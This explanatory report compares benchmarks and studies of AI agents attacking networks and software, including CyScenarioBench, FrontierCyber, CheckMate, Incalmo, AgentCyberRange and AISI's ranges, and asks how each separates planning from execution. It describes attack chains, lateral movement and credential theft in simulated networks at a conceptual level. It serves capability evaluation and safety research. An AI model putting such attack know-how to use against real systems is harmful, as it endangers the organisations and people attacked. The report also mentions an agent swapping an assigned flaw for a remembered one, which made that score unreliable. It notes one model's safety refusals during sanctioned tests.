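| XBOW set | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in applications | No, it ends at the first break-in | Agent searches within one application | Proof of the exploit | Partly; XBOW has released a set of web challenges |
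| CyScenarioBench | Carrying out a whole operation | Yes | Several possible paths, with dead ends | Reaching the scenario's objective | No |
| FrontierCyber | Reaching a fixed objective on real, current systems | Mostly one system, often with several dependent steps | Nobody knows a route in advance | Finding a hidden flag | Design and results only |
| MHBench | Attacking ten simulated networks of 25–50 hosts | Yes | Agent explores the network | Reaching the attack's end goal | Not at the time of the 2025 review |
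| AgentCyberRange | Breaking into 15 web applications and spreading through 8 networks | Yes, in the networks | Agent explores, but starts the network stage with a foothold | Automated verification of each result | Yes |
| AISI's ranges | Attacking a corporate network (32 steps) or an industrial control system (7 steps) | Yes | Firewalls and dead ends | Final goal, with a count of steps completed | No |

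AgentCyberRange, an open benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 156 internal hosts, more than most similar benchmarks, but it tests breaking in separately from spreading through the network. An agent can therefore do well at the second stage without having succeeded at the first, so a yes in the third column needs some care.

### What single-skill benchmarks measure

Cybench was for some time the standard public test. Its 40 capture-the-flag tasks come from four professional-level competitions, according to Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *Cybench*. The best score without subtasks rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive security skills, often for the models' developers. In 2026 two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, solved every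 task on every attempt in the 35-task subset that Anthropic runs. Anthropic now considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models.

CyberGym (2025) uses real software instead of puzzles. The agent reads a description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to produce an input that triggers it. This tests the agent's ability to read and reason about code, but doesn't require it to move through a network. He and colleagues reported a best score of 17.9% at launch. Claude Mythos Preview later reached 83%.

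ExploitBench tests whether an agent can exploit a flaw as well as trigger it, using 41 published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent gets the source code, a short description of the flaw, and the fix that removed it, but no working example of an attack. A grading program then checks for 16 signs of progress in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running the agent's own code. An agent that reaches the last tier gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the share of the 16 signs it showed over five attempts.

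In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* listed ExploitBench among the new benchmarks on which models still had room to improve. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that Astra's familiarity with old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that. A security engineer would consider this resourceful, but it makes the result unreliable as a measure of skill at exploiting the assigned flaw.

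A penetration-testing agent built by the company XBOW reached first place on HackerOne, a site where people report software flaws for rewards. Missotten and colleagues note that its tests cover web, cloud and mobile weaknesses but nothing after the first break-in. The ranking is therefore good evidence that the agent can find ways into a system, but no evidence of what it would do once inside.

When these tests saturate, developers tend to replace them with harder tests of the same kind. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench and adopted four public benchmarks: ExploitBench; ExploitGym, which has 869 exploit-writing challenges; SEC-bench Pro, on finding flaws in JavaScript engines; and SRE-Bench, on working out what a program does without its source code. In all four, the agent works on one program at a time. Irregular's CyScenarioBench is the only test in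 the published set that requires a whole multi-stage operation. Anthropic added CyScenarioBench to the tests it reports in July 2026, for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, lists four capability tests, and CyScenarioBench is not among them.

### Don't hard single-host tasks need long plans too?

The label "single-skill" is slightly misleading for the hardest of these benchmarks, because they also require agents to chain steps. Even a medium challenge in Irregular's exploit set takes several steps, such as combining two or more weaknesses. OpenAI also had Astra attack a current browser, with experts present who could not give it ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws and had a working chain of them after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack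 to the official release. An agent that works for 41 hours without hints has chosen between leads, remembered what it learned and recovered from failures. It may well have planned more than an agent that crosses a three-host network with one obvious route.

But the agent has to plan around different constraints. OpenAI gave Astra the browser's source code and copies to experiment on, so it could study the target in full before acting, and a failed attempt would waste only time. An intruder at Harrow has neither, and has to decide what to do while most of the target is hidden and some mistakes are permanent.

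Some evidence from 2025 suggests that agents can become skilled at attacking a single machine before they can work reliably across a network. On the hardest of its self-contained tasks, which require chaining several weaknesses, Irregular saw success rates rise from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. In the same period, Irregular found that models still struggled to keep track of a network or change course when a path closed, and that longer attack chains were an effective barrier. The figures average over different models and scaffolds, so this was not a controlled comparison.

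### CyScenarioBench

CyScenarioBench is Irregular's attempt to test whole operations. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes four stages for building each scenario. First, the company's staff study real incidents. They then extract the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it, with the preconditions for each step. Finally, they build a new environment around the tree, with a layout that has never appeared in a published puzzle.

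The tree allows testing at three levels. A task is a single skill. A path is one branch of the tree, where the agent must carry out several steps in order. This tests planning over a long run but leaves out much of the operation. A campaign is the full simulation, with several possible routes, uncertainty and things that go wrong. At Harrow, using the delivery login would be a task, and going from the web server to the database would be a path. A campaign would start from outside, with the whole network in place, including the guest account.

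Besides computers, some of the environments include simulated employees whose wariness depends on their job, meeting recordings that an agent may need to understand, and monitoring tools that respond to its actions. The agent has to work out which credentials open which hosts and decide whether a step is worth the risk of an alarm.

Irregular records both whether a run fails and how. Its failure categories include drifting from the context, choosing the wrong branch, planning into a dead end, troubleshooting poorly, and assuming an impossible change of state, such as when an agent acts as if it controls a host it never entered. These categories come closer to measuring planning than a pass rate does. But Irregular admits that its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long run are still coarse, and its published results for recent models are mainly success rates.

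The company keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training. As a result, outsiders cannot check how many hosts and false trails a scenario contains, or whether it has an easy shortcut.

#### How Irregular scores a scenario's difficulty

Before any model attempts a scenario, its designers rate how hard it would be for a human. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains the method. The designers split the scenario into steps and rate each one on five capabilities: finding flaws, writing exploits, gathering information, staying hidden and deceiving people. They combine these into one score per step. Planning gets a single rating for the whole scenario, because it consists of holding the steps together. With *P* for planning (0 to 10) and *s₁* to *sₙ* for the scores of the *n* steps, the total is

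*P*/5 + ln(e^*s₁* + … + e^*sₙ* − (*n* − 1))

Irregular assumes that difficulty grows roughly exponentially with the score. The formula therefore converts the scores into difficulties, adds them up and converts the sum back into a score. The subtraction at the end ensures that steps with a score of zero add nothing.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario, published by MITRE, that imitates a Russian espionage group. The hardest step, moving to a second host, has a difficulty score of 3.4, which is within reach of a newcomer to security research. The whole scenario scores 5.4, a level that requires an experienced researcher. Planning contributes 0.84 points to that score (a rating of 4.2, divided by five).

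Length also has a large effect. By the same formula, 32 steps that each score 3.0 come to 6.4 before any points for planning. The maximum planning score raises the total to 8.4, which is in the expert range, even though a newcomer could do every step. This fits the arithmetic at the start of this section. However, the divisor of five, which limits planning to two points, is only Irregular's best current estimate. The scale also describes difficulty for people, and a step that is easy for a human expert may be hard for a model, or the reverse.

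### FrontierCyber

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* measures whether a model can break into real, current products, such as phones, databases and browsers, when nobody has planted a weakness or knows whether one exists. Each challenge has an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system under attack, with as many of its normal defences as the set-up allows. The objective is a fixed result, such as reading a protected file. The configuration sets where the agent starts, what tools and information it has, and how much time or text it may use. The agent proves success by recovering a hidden value that appears only when it achieves the objective.

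The evaluators do not know a route to a solution themselves, so they cannot reveal one to the model, and they cannot know how hard a challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as how readable the code is, how closely other researchers have examined it and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and compares the predictions with how models perform.

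The company plants markers to detect partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on one phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if an agent working through the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the objective.

FrontierCyber falls between the single-skill tests and the chaining tests. Some challenges require a sequence of dependent exploits. In one, a model combined several weaknesses in a phone to reach private information. But most of the challenges Irregular describes involve a single device or piece of software. Irregular's list of future extensions includes networks where an agent has to move between hosts and credentials.

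Scores also become outdated quickly, because a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and 34 of 226 (15%) in the later comparison with Astra. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that Sol improved.

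### The GPT-6 Astra results

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on both suites and on 22 "atomic" challenges, each with one well-defined objective. The OpenAI system card adds the number of Elite challenges and Sol's scenario count.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
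| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber's difficulty bands did not separate the challenges quite as intended. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so a "Hard" label doesn't necessarily mean that a challenge is hard for a model. Irregular warns that individual predictions can be wrong and recommends looking at the whole suite, which shows clear improvement. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges, so it has not shown that it can solve challenges at that level, but it may still be able to solve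 some. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving each would miss all seven about 13% of the time.

Astra can do more kinds of operation in CyScenarioBench than Sol, and it is more dependable at the ones it can do. Assuming every scenario had the same number of attempts, Sol succeeded in about 45% of its attempts at the six scenarios it could solve, and Astra in about 66% of its attempts at its nine. Solving nine scenarios at Sol's 45% rate would have given an average of about 40% across the benchmark, compared with Sol's 27% and Astra's 59%. The improvement per step may be modest. In a ten-step scenario, raising the success rate from 27% to 59% takes an increase from about 88% to 95% per step.

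#### "At least once" is not an average

Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges (91%) at least once. This single-skill result is not comparable to its 59% on scenarios, which test chaining, because the two numbers measure different things. A challenge counts as solved at least once if any attempt succeeds, so the count goes up with the number of attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each of *k* independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, that chance is 41% after five attempts and 88% after twenty, although the agent's average success rate is still 10%.

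The two measures rank Sol and Astra differently on the atomic challenges. Irregular found in the earlier round that Sol had solved all 22 challenges at least once, and Astra has solved 20. But Astra has the higher average success rate in every domain of the later comparison. Its average was perfect in two domains, so both of its unsolved challenges were in evasion, where it seems to succeed often on some challenges and never on others.

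The count suits an attacker who can retry freely, since one success is enough. The average is more relevant when the first failure triggers an alarm, because the attacker then has only one try. Comparing single skills with chains requires the same measure for both. For Astra, that means comparing nine of ten scenarios with 20 of 22 challenges, or an average of 59% with averages of 100%, 100% and 52%.

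Even the matched averages don't show whether poor planning caused the gap between Sol's 94% on atomic network attacks and its 27% on scenarios. A chain of about 21 steps, each with a 94% success rate, would succeed 27% of the time without any planning failures. Just two steps as hard for Sol as the evasion challenges, at 51% each, would also lower a chain's success rate to about 26%.

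## How can a test tell planning from execution?

An evaluator can't tell from scores alone whether poor planning caused GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on whole scenarios than on single tasks, because finishing a scenario takes both a sound plan and working commands. To find out which was missing, the evaluator has to hold one constant and vary the other.

Researchers have published two test designs meant to separate planning from execution. One gives part of the agent's work to ordinary software, so that the model mostly plans or mostly executes. The other keeps the agent the same and varies how much information it has about the network before it starts.

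### What a clean experiment would need

Suppose an evaluator could replace either half of an agent that attacks Harrow Tiles. For planning, the replacement is an expert who knows the network and names each next step. For execution, it is a set of tested programs that reliably carry out whatever step the agent names. That gives four combinations, shown here with invented success rates:

| | Agent executes | Tested programs execute |
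|---|---|---|
| **Agent plans** | 18% | 60% |
| **Expert plans** | 30% | 100% |

This agent makes a good enough plan 60% of the time and carries out such a plan 30% of the time. If its success at planning and its success at execution are independent, it finishes 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of its runs unaided.

In the table, the share of failures attributed to planning depends on how good execution is. Adding the expert raises the success rate by 12 points (18% to 30%) for the unaided agent, but by 40 points (60% to 100%) once the tested programs are in place. In both cases, the expert multiplies the success rate by 1.67. A gain in points from better planning therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how good execution was.

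Planning and execution may also interfere with each other. An agent that fills its memory with error messages from faulty commands will probably plan worse and so finish fewer than 18% of its runs. An evaluator would have to run all four combinations to notice this.

### CheckMate: software keeps the plan

CheckMate, the system in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, roughly covers the left-hand column. It puts a classical planner, the kind of program that solves PDDL problems, in charge of a language model. The planner holds a list of facts about the target and a library of ready-made actions with their preconditions. Each round then goes like this:

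1. The planner works out which actions it can reach from the current facts, and lists the possible next steps towards them.
2. A language model picks one step from the list.
3. A language model agent carries out the step, following a template that already contains most of the command.
4. Fixed rules or a language model turn the output into new facts for the planner.

The last step lets CheckMate plan without knowing what a scan will find. CheckMate marks the findings as unknown and fills them in after the scan.

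At Harrow, the planner would add the password from the settings file to its list of facts. It would then list trying the password on the administrator account as a possible step until the agent did so, however much other output arrived first. The model could still choose a different step, but it could not lose track of the password.

He et al. summarise CheckMate as a symbolic planner with a language model that translates scan results. This summary omits the second step, in which the model chooses among the actions that the planner has identified as possible. Because the planner takes over remembering and narrowing the options, but not choosing, comparing CheckMate with and without its planner tests only part of planning.

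#### The results

The researchers drew 120 targets at random from Vulhub, a public collection of programs with known weaknesses, and disguised them so that a model could not recognise them. They compared each run by hand with the known solution and recorded which of eleven milestones the run had reached. The first milestone is finding the services on a target, the fifth is a working exploit, the seventh is an interactive session with an ordinary user's rights, and the ninth is a session with administrator rights. The tenth is lateral movement, and the eleventh is obtaining credentials or private data.

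CheckMate reached the seventh milestone in 88% of attempts. The strongest competitor was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4.5 with no special preparation. CheckMate improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20%, mainly at the sixth and seventh milestones.

CheckMate was also cheaper and faster than Claude Code. On 20 targets that both systems could solve, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes. These figures were 53% and 54% lower than Claude Code's, which implies that Claude Code averaged about $1.45 and 17 minutes. Using only these targets makes the price comparison fair, but it excludes any target that one system failed to solve.

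CheckMate's results also varied less between runs than Claude Code's. CheckMate solved every task on all three attempts, while Claude Code did so for 75% of the tasks. The standard deviation of cost was 13% of the average for CheckMate and 45% for Claude Code.

#### Was it the planner?

CheckMate adds a library of prepared commands as well as a planner, so better execution could account for some of the gain. The researchers ran two controls without the planner. In one, Claude Code could search a database describing more than 14,000 specialised tools and modules, which gave it extra knowledge. In the other, it had to update a structured plan file after every command, which gave it an orderly memory. Both changes made Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was still the cheapest, fastest and most consistent.

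This is decent evidence that the planner contributes something. It doesn't isolate the planner completely, because the agent with the database still had to write its own commands, while CheckMate's templates supply most of each command. Every version also broke in, so the controls compare cost and consistency but can't show whether a planner lets an agent finish an attack it couldn't finish without one.

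One case shows how hard it is to label a failure even with a full transcript. The target was an old messaging program, which CheckMate broke into in three steps and Claude Code in 26. Claude Code's first scan failed because it lacked a permission that it could have given itself. It wrote its own scanner instead, covered the target in small pieces, and later dropped several attacks halfway. The trouble began with a faulty command, which is a failure of execution, and grew because the agent chose a long detour, which is a failure of planning. (The step counts also flatter CheckMate, whose first step bundled a full scan with several follow-up checks.)

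Sonnet 4.5 in a different scaffold did not reach the third milestone on any target, and neither did Claude Code with a weaker OpenAI model, o4-mini. Changing either the scaffold or the model alone removed nearly all of the performance, so it makes no sense to credit a fixed share of it to each.

The larger limitation is that each target is a single application, and the researchers acknowledge that such targets may offer no path to the last four milestones. CheckMate's results therefore provide very little evidence about lateral movement, or about whether a planner helps an agent keep track of several hosts.

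### Incalmo: the model plans and fixed code executes

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite arrangement on whole networks. In its system, also called Incalmo, the model specifies only five kinds of high-level task: scan a network, move to another host, gain more rights, search a host for information, and copy data out. Ordinary programs turn each task into commands and run them.

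Incalmo also keeps a database of everything the agent has found and an attack graph that grows as the agent learns more and can provide possible routes to a given host. At Harrow, the model would request a search of the web server, and a program would look in the usual places and store the password it found. The model would never have to read the full list of files, which can be long. In one run without Incalmo, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

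Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of simulated networks, for their tests. An early version had ten networks, and the current one has 40, each with 22 to 50 hosts. Some imitate real breaches, such as the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. An attack takes between 5 and 104 tasks, depending on the network. The networks have no defenders, and every weakness is publicly known.

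The main comparison covers the top row of the two-by-two table. With Sonnet 4 as planner, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. When the model wrote its own commands, using a prompt the researchers had prepared with an expert, it succeeded on 3.

A network counts as a success here if the agent captured at least one valuable host or file in at least one of five attempts. This measure is generous, like any "at least once" score. By stricter measures, Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks and captured everything of value in 9 across the five attempts combined. When the model wrote its own commands, it never succeeded on all five attempts in any network and never captured more than 24% of what a network held.

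#### Taking Incalmo apart

To find out which part of Incalmo mattered, the researchers removed or replaced parts of it on a smaller set of networks:

| Version | Networks tried | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system, ten different models | 10 | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Model can't consult the database or attack graph | 10 | 1 to 5 fewer than the complete system |
| 19 low-level actions in place of the five tasks, ten models | 10 | 0 with any model |
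| Language model agents execute all five tasks | 3 | 0 |
| Language model agent executes only lateral movement | 3 | 3 |

The version with low-level actions is the most informative about planning. It provided 19 ready-made actions, so the model did not have to write an exploit and could still consult the database and attack graph. None of the ten models captured anything. Working commands were evidently not enough when the model had to choose and order so many small ones. The five tasks seem to help partly by shortening the plan.

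The last two rows show that execution matters too. Sonnet 3.5's plans succeeded on all three networks when programs carried out most of the tasks, but on none when language model agents carried out all of them. Compounding failures might explain this. If an attack needs all five kinds of task and an agent gets each kind right 60% of the time, replacing one program with an agent leaves a 60% chance of success, and replacing all five leaves 8%. The test was also small and allowed each agent only ten exchanges per task.

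The jump from 3 networks to 37 does not measure execution alone, because Incalmo makes much of the planning easier as well as making commands reliable. It reduces the number of decisions the model has to make, records what the agent has found and suggests routes.

The model's part of the work still seems to matter. Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, an open-source MITRE tool that chooses from a library of more than 1,000 actions without using a language model. Caldera failed on their ten test networks. It frequently attacked the machine it was running on, which was supposed to be its base. Incalmo uses some of Caldera's code for controlling captured hosts, so the two systems overlap in what they can do and differ mainly in how they decide what to do. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but a library of working attacks clearly needs a competent planner.

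#### Where the planning still failed

The researchers read the logs of the models that wrote their own commands. Depending on the network and model, 47% to 90% of the tasks the models attempted were irrelevant to the attack. Of the relevant tasks, they carried out 6% to 41% incorrectly. By this count, bad choices were more common than bad execution. But bad execution can also lead to bad choices, because an agent whose exploit fails on one host can't see what lies beyond that host and will spend its time on wrong routes.

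With Incalmo handling the commands, the remaining failures are easier to interpret. On all three networks where the agent failed, it needed to scan from outside and then again from inside. The model did not seem to realise that the two scans could give different results. At Harrow, such an agent would scan the shop from the internet, get into the web server, and never look for the office computer behind it. On other networks, the model captured one valuable item and stopped, although it could have queried the attack graph for further routes. These are fairly pure planning failures, and they could not have been identified from scores without the logs.

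Incalmo is reliable partly because it was built for the test. In an earlier version with ten networks, models fully compromised five and partly compromised four. Anthropic notes in its summary of that version that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that real networks would need new ones. Tailored tools are an advantage in an experiment about planning, because the evaluator wants execution to be as close to perfect as possible, but they make the result of 37 out of 40 a poor forecast of how Incalmo would perform elsewhere.

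### AgentCyberRange: changing what the agent knows

Replacing half of an agent produces a different agent, and the evaluator may learn more about the replacement than about the model. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in AgentCyberRange by leaving each agent unchanged and giving it hints.

The eight networks contain 156 internal hosts, but only 43 are on an attack route. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services. Each network has three to six hosts on the route, spread over separate sections, and only certain hosts connect one section to the next. The agent gets only the addresses of a few entry points and has to break into the first host itself, although the researchers describe this part of the benchmark as starting from a foothold. It proves each capture by leaving a marker file on the host, in a protected folder if the task requires administrator rights. It has up to 500 steps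 and two hours.

The agent attempts each network at three levels of information. At the lowest, it knows only the entry points. At the middle, it also knows the topology, meaning the sections of the network and the hosts that connect them. At the highest, it also knows the weaknesses, which can include published flaws, faulty settings and the locations of exposed passwords.

For Harrow, an agent at the lowest level would get only the shop's address. The middle level would add a map showing that the web server connects to the office computer, and the office computer to the database. The highest level would leave the agent little to plan, because it would also know that the shop software is out of date, that a settings file contains a password, and that the accounting program has a saved connection.

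These are the average shares of targets that each agent captured over three attempts:

| Model and scaffold | Entry points only | Plus topology | Plus weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
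| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

#### What the hints isolate

GPT-5.5 gained 14.6 points from the full set of hints, almost all of it from the hints about weaknesses. The network map alone added less than a point, and three of the other models did slightly worse with it. A lack of knowledge about the network's layout was therefore not what limited these agents.

The effect of giving the agent the weaknesses is harder to interpret. The agent learns from them which hosts are worth attacking, so it can ignore the decoys and has fewer choices to get wrong. It also learns what is wrong with each host without having to discover it, and may learn where a password is without having to search. The 14.6-point gain could come from better choices, saved time or added knowledge, and only better choices count as planning in the sense used here.

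The score also magnifies the effect of some hints. An agent can't reach a host deep in the network until it has captured the ones before it. If a hint gets an agent past the second of six hosts, the agent may go on to capture three more that it already had the skill to capture, and all of them count toward the hint's measured effect.

Even with hints that gave it the map and the weaknesses, GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the targets. It still had to put the steps in order, write working attacks, keep its connections open and remember what it had captured. It would help to add a fourth hint level that gives the agent the complete route in order. Any remaining failures would then be mostly failures of execution, and the difference between the third and fourth levels would come closer to measuring planning.

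The same design produces different results on the benchmark's other half, which tests breaking into web applications. GPT-5.5 rose from 16.1% to 32.1% when it learned which pages had weaknesses, and only to 33.0% when it also learned what kind they were. However, the middle level gives the agent more precise information on websites, where it learns exactly which pages to attack, than in networks, where it receives a map that still includes decoys. The results therefore don't establish that knowing the location of weaknesses helps on websites but not in networks. A fairer comparison would mark the vulnerable hosts on the network map without describing their weaknesses.

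#### How firm the numbers are

GPT-5.5's published rates of 31.7% and 46.3% match 13 and 19 out of 41 targets. However, the list of networks gives 43 hosts on the attack routes, and no whole number out of 43 gives either rate. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Two of the hosts may have had no working marker, or the two counts may define a target differently. The difference barely affects the result. If the two missing hosts count as failures every time, GPT-5.5's rates fall to 30.2% and 44.2%, and its gain from the hints is 14.0 points rather than 14.6.

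Variation between runs matters more. Without hints, GPT-5.5 captured 31.7% of the targets on average, but 43.9% at least once in three attempts. With all the hints, it captured 68.3% at least once in three attempts. In one attempt it failed to get into a service with a ready-made exploit, but in another, with the same information, it wrote its own and got in. A single attempt can be misleading. Kimi-2.6's reported single-attempt score was 12.2%, more than double its three-attempt average. If that attempt was one of the three, the other two averaged about 2.4%.

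Results for targets in the same network are correlated, so three attempts at each of 41 targets provide evidence closer to eight independent observations, one per network, than to 123. Differences of a few points between levels are therefore probably noise, including the apparent drop in Opus 4.7's score when it was given the map.

Opus 4.7 refused to continue on safety grounds in twelve runs, and the researchers excluded those runs from its rates. Each model had 72 network runs, 24 at each level, so the exclusions removed a sixth of Opus's runs and could have removed up to half of those at one level. The remaining runs estimate what Opus can do when it cooperates, which is worth knowing. But if it refused more often on some networks than on others, its three columns cover different mixtures of networks, which could explain part of its rise from 10.6% to 30.1%.

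#### What the failed runs looked like

Liu and colleagues read a selection of failed runs and found that the agents repeatedly spent time on hosts with no usable weakness, whereas a human tester would have ranked the hosts by how promising they looked. This wastes many steps, since 72% of the hosts are off the route. The map didn't show which hosts to skip, which helps explain why it was so little use.

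The other problem came after a successful break-in. In one network, the agent had to get into a company wiki, search it for a login to the code repository, and read the code to find a flaw in another application. Agents took over the wiki but then failed to search it properly. An agent at Harrow would make the same mistake if it took over the web server but never opened the settings file. None of the six agents solved the wiki case without hints. PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold that Deng and colleagues built for penetration testing, failed too.

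The researchers conclude that exploring and planning a multi-step attack are the main bottlenecks. The failed runs are better evidence for this than the hint levels, though the selected runs don't show how common each problem was.

### Do models need an external planner?

CheckMate argues that language models lose track of long attacks and need a structured planner outside the model. Other evidence from the same period offers some support for this view. He and colleagues report that models were weakest at the decision-making stage in PentestEval, a 2025 benchmark that grades each stage of a penetration test separately.

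Agents don't always need a planner, however, because several have completed chained attacks without one. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 worked through most of a three-part network using only Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. It dismissed several unpromising targets, broke into an entry host and gained administrator rights. It then found a login in a database there and used it to enter the second part of the network. From there it reached a host in the third part, but failed to find the last set of credentials. This was one of its better runs, but in it GPT-5.5 chose between targets and remembered and reused what it found.

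The Incalmo networks allow a more direct comparison between model generations. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks using only standard tools, whereas earlier models had needed the special toolkit. On the Equifax network, Sonnet 4.5 copied all the simulated personal data in two of five attempts.

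Anthropic also compared Sonnet 4.5's behaviour with Sonnet 3.5's. Without the toolkit, Sonnet 3.5 misread the situation and gave up, while Sonnet 4.5 worked through the attack in a sensible order. Sonnet 4.5 could also write an exploit that Sonnet 3.5 could not. Both planning and execution had improved, so the comparison can't show which one had been holding Sonnet 3.5 back.

Models have since advanced well beyond Sonnet 4.5. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to and given access. A planner designed to make up for the weaknesses of 2025 models may add much less to a model like that.

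Better scaffolds can still make a large difference to weaker models. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models with a score of 13. When Booz Allen added software that connected the model to hacking tools and kept it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, closing a gap of 67 points. The exact figure deserves some caution because this is a press account of a consultancy's own test. The software supplied tools as well as direction, so the result supports the view that scaffolds matter in general but doesn't show that Sonnet 5 needed a planner.

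The studies support a narrower claim than CheckMate makes. An external planner made a 2025 model cheaper to run, more consistent and somewhat more successful on single applications. Nobody has shown that current models need one to attack a network, and the CheckMate experiment could not have shown it, because its targets gave an attacker almost nowhere to move to. The natural test would be to run a current model on MHBench or AgentCyberRange with and without CheckMate's planner, giving both versions the same prepared commands.

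## How far do current models get in simulated networks?

By late 2026, the best models could take over a simulated company network on their own, even one whose designers had tried to secure it. AISI tests this by giving a model a goal and a whole network to attack. In April, the leading model completed the attack on a weakly defended network in three of ten runs. In November, a newer model completed the attack on a hardened network in all twelve of its runs.

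### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a range that simulates an attack on a small company with around 20 hosts in four subnets (separate sections of a network). The Decoder explains that the agent starts without any logins and has to steal them as it goes. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The steps are sequential, so a score of 22 means that the agent completed the first 22 steps.

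Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The attack also requires an agent to get through ordinary IT systems.

Both ranges are easy targets in some respects. Their designers put in weaknesses that lead to the goal, and the agent starts with access to the network. Nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

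#### April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of AISI's ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run, but three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps. The seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than a typical Opus 4.6 run. Much of the difference between the two models therefore comes from the three finished runs.

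The unfinished runs also suggest that some steps are harder than others. If all the steps were equally hard, an agent that finishes 30% of its runs would need a success rate of about 96% per step, and its failed runs would end after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed runs ended after about 18, as one would expect if the early steps are easy and some later ones are much harder. However, there were only seven failed runs, and some may have ended because the tokens ran out. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit, and expects that it would have got further with more tokens.

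Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT sections, so its failure is not evidence that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Digital Today reported, in an account of AISI's first tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower. An agent that succeeds at 96% of steps would finish a seven-step attack about 77% of the time, so Cooling Tower's seven steps must be harder than those of The Last Ones, or must each cover more work.

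#### May 2026

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

The rise from three runs to six is not strong evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least three runs ahead about 13% of the time by chance. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI points out that capability can jump notably without a new model release. A test result for a named model can therefore go out of date even if the name stays the same.

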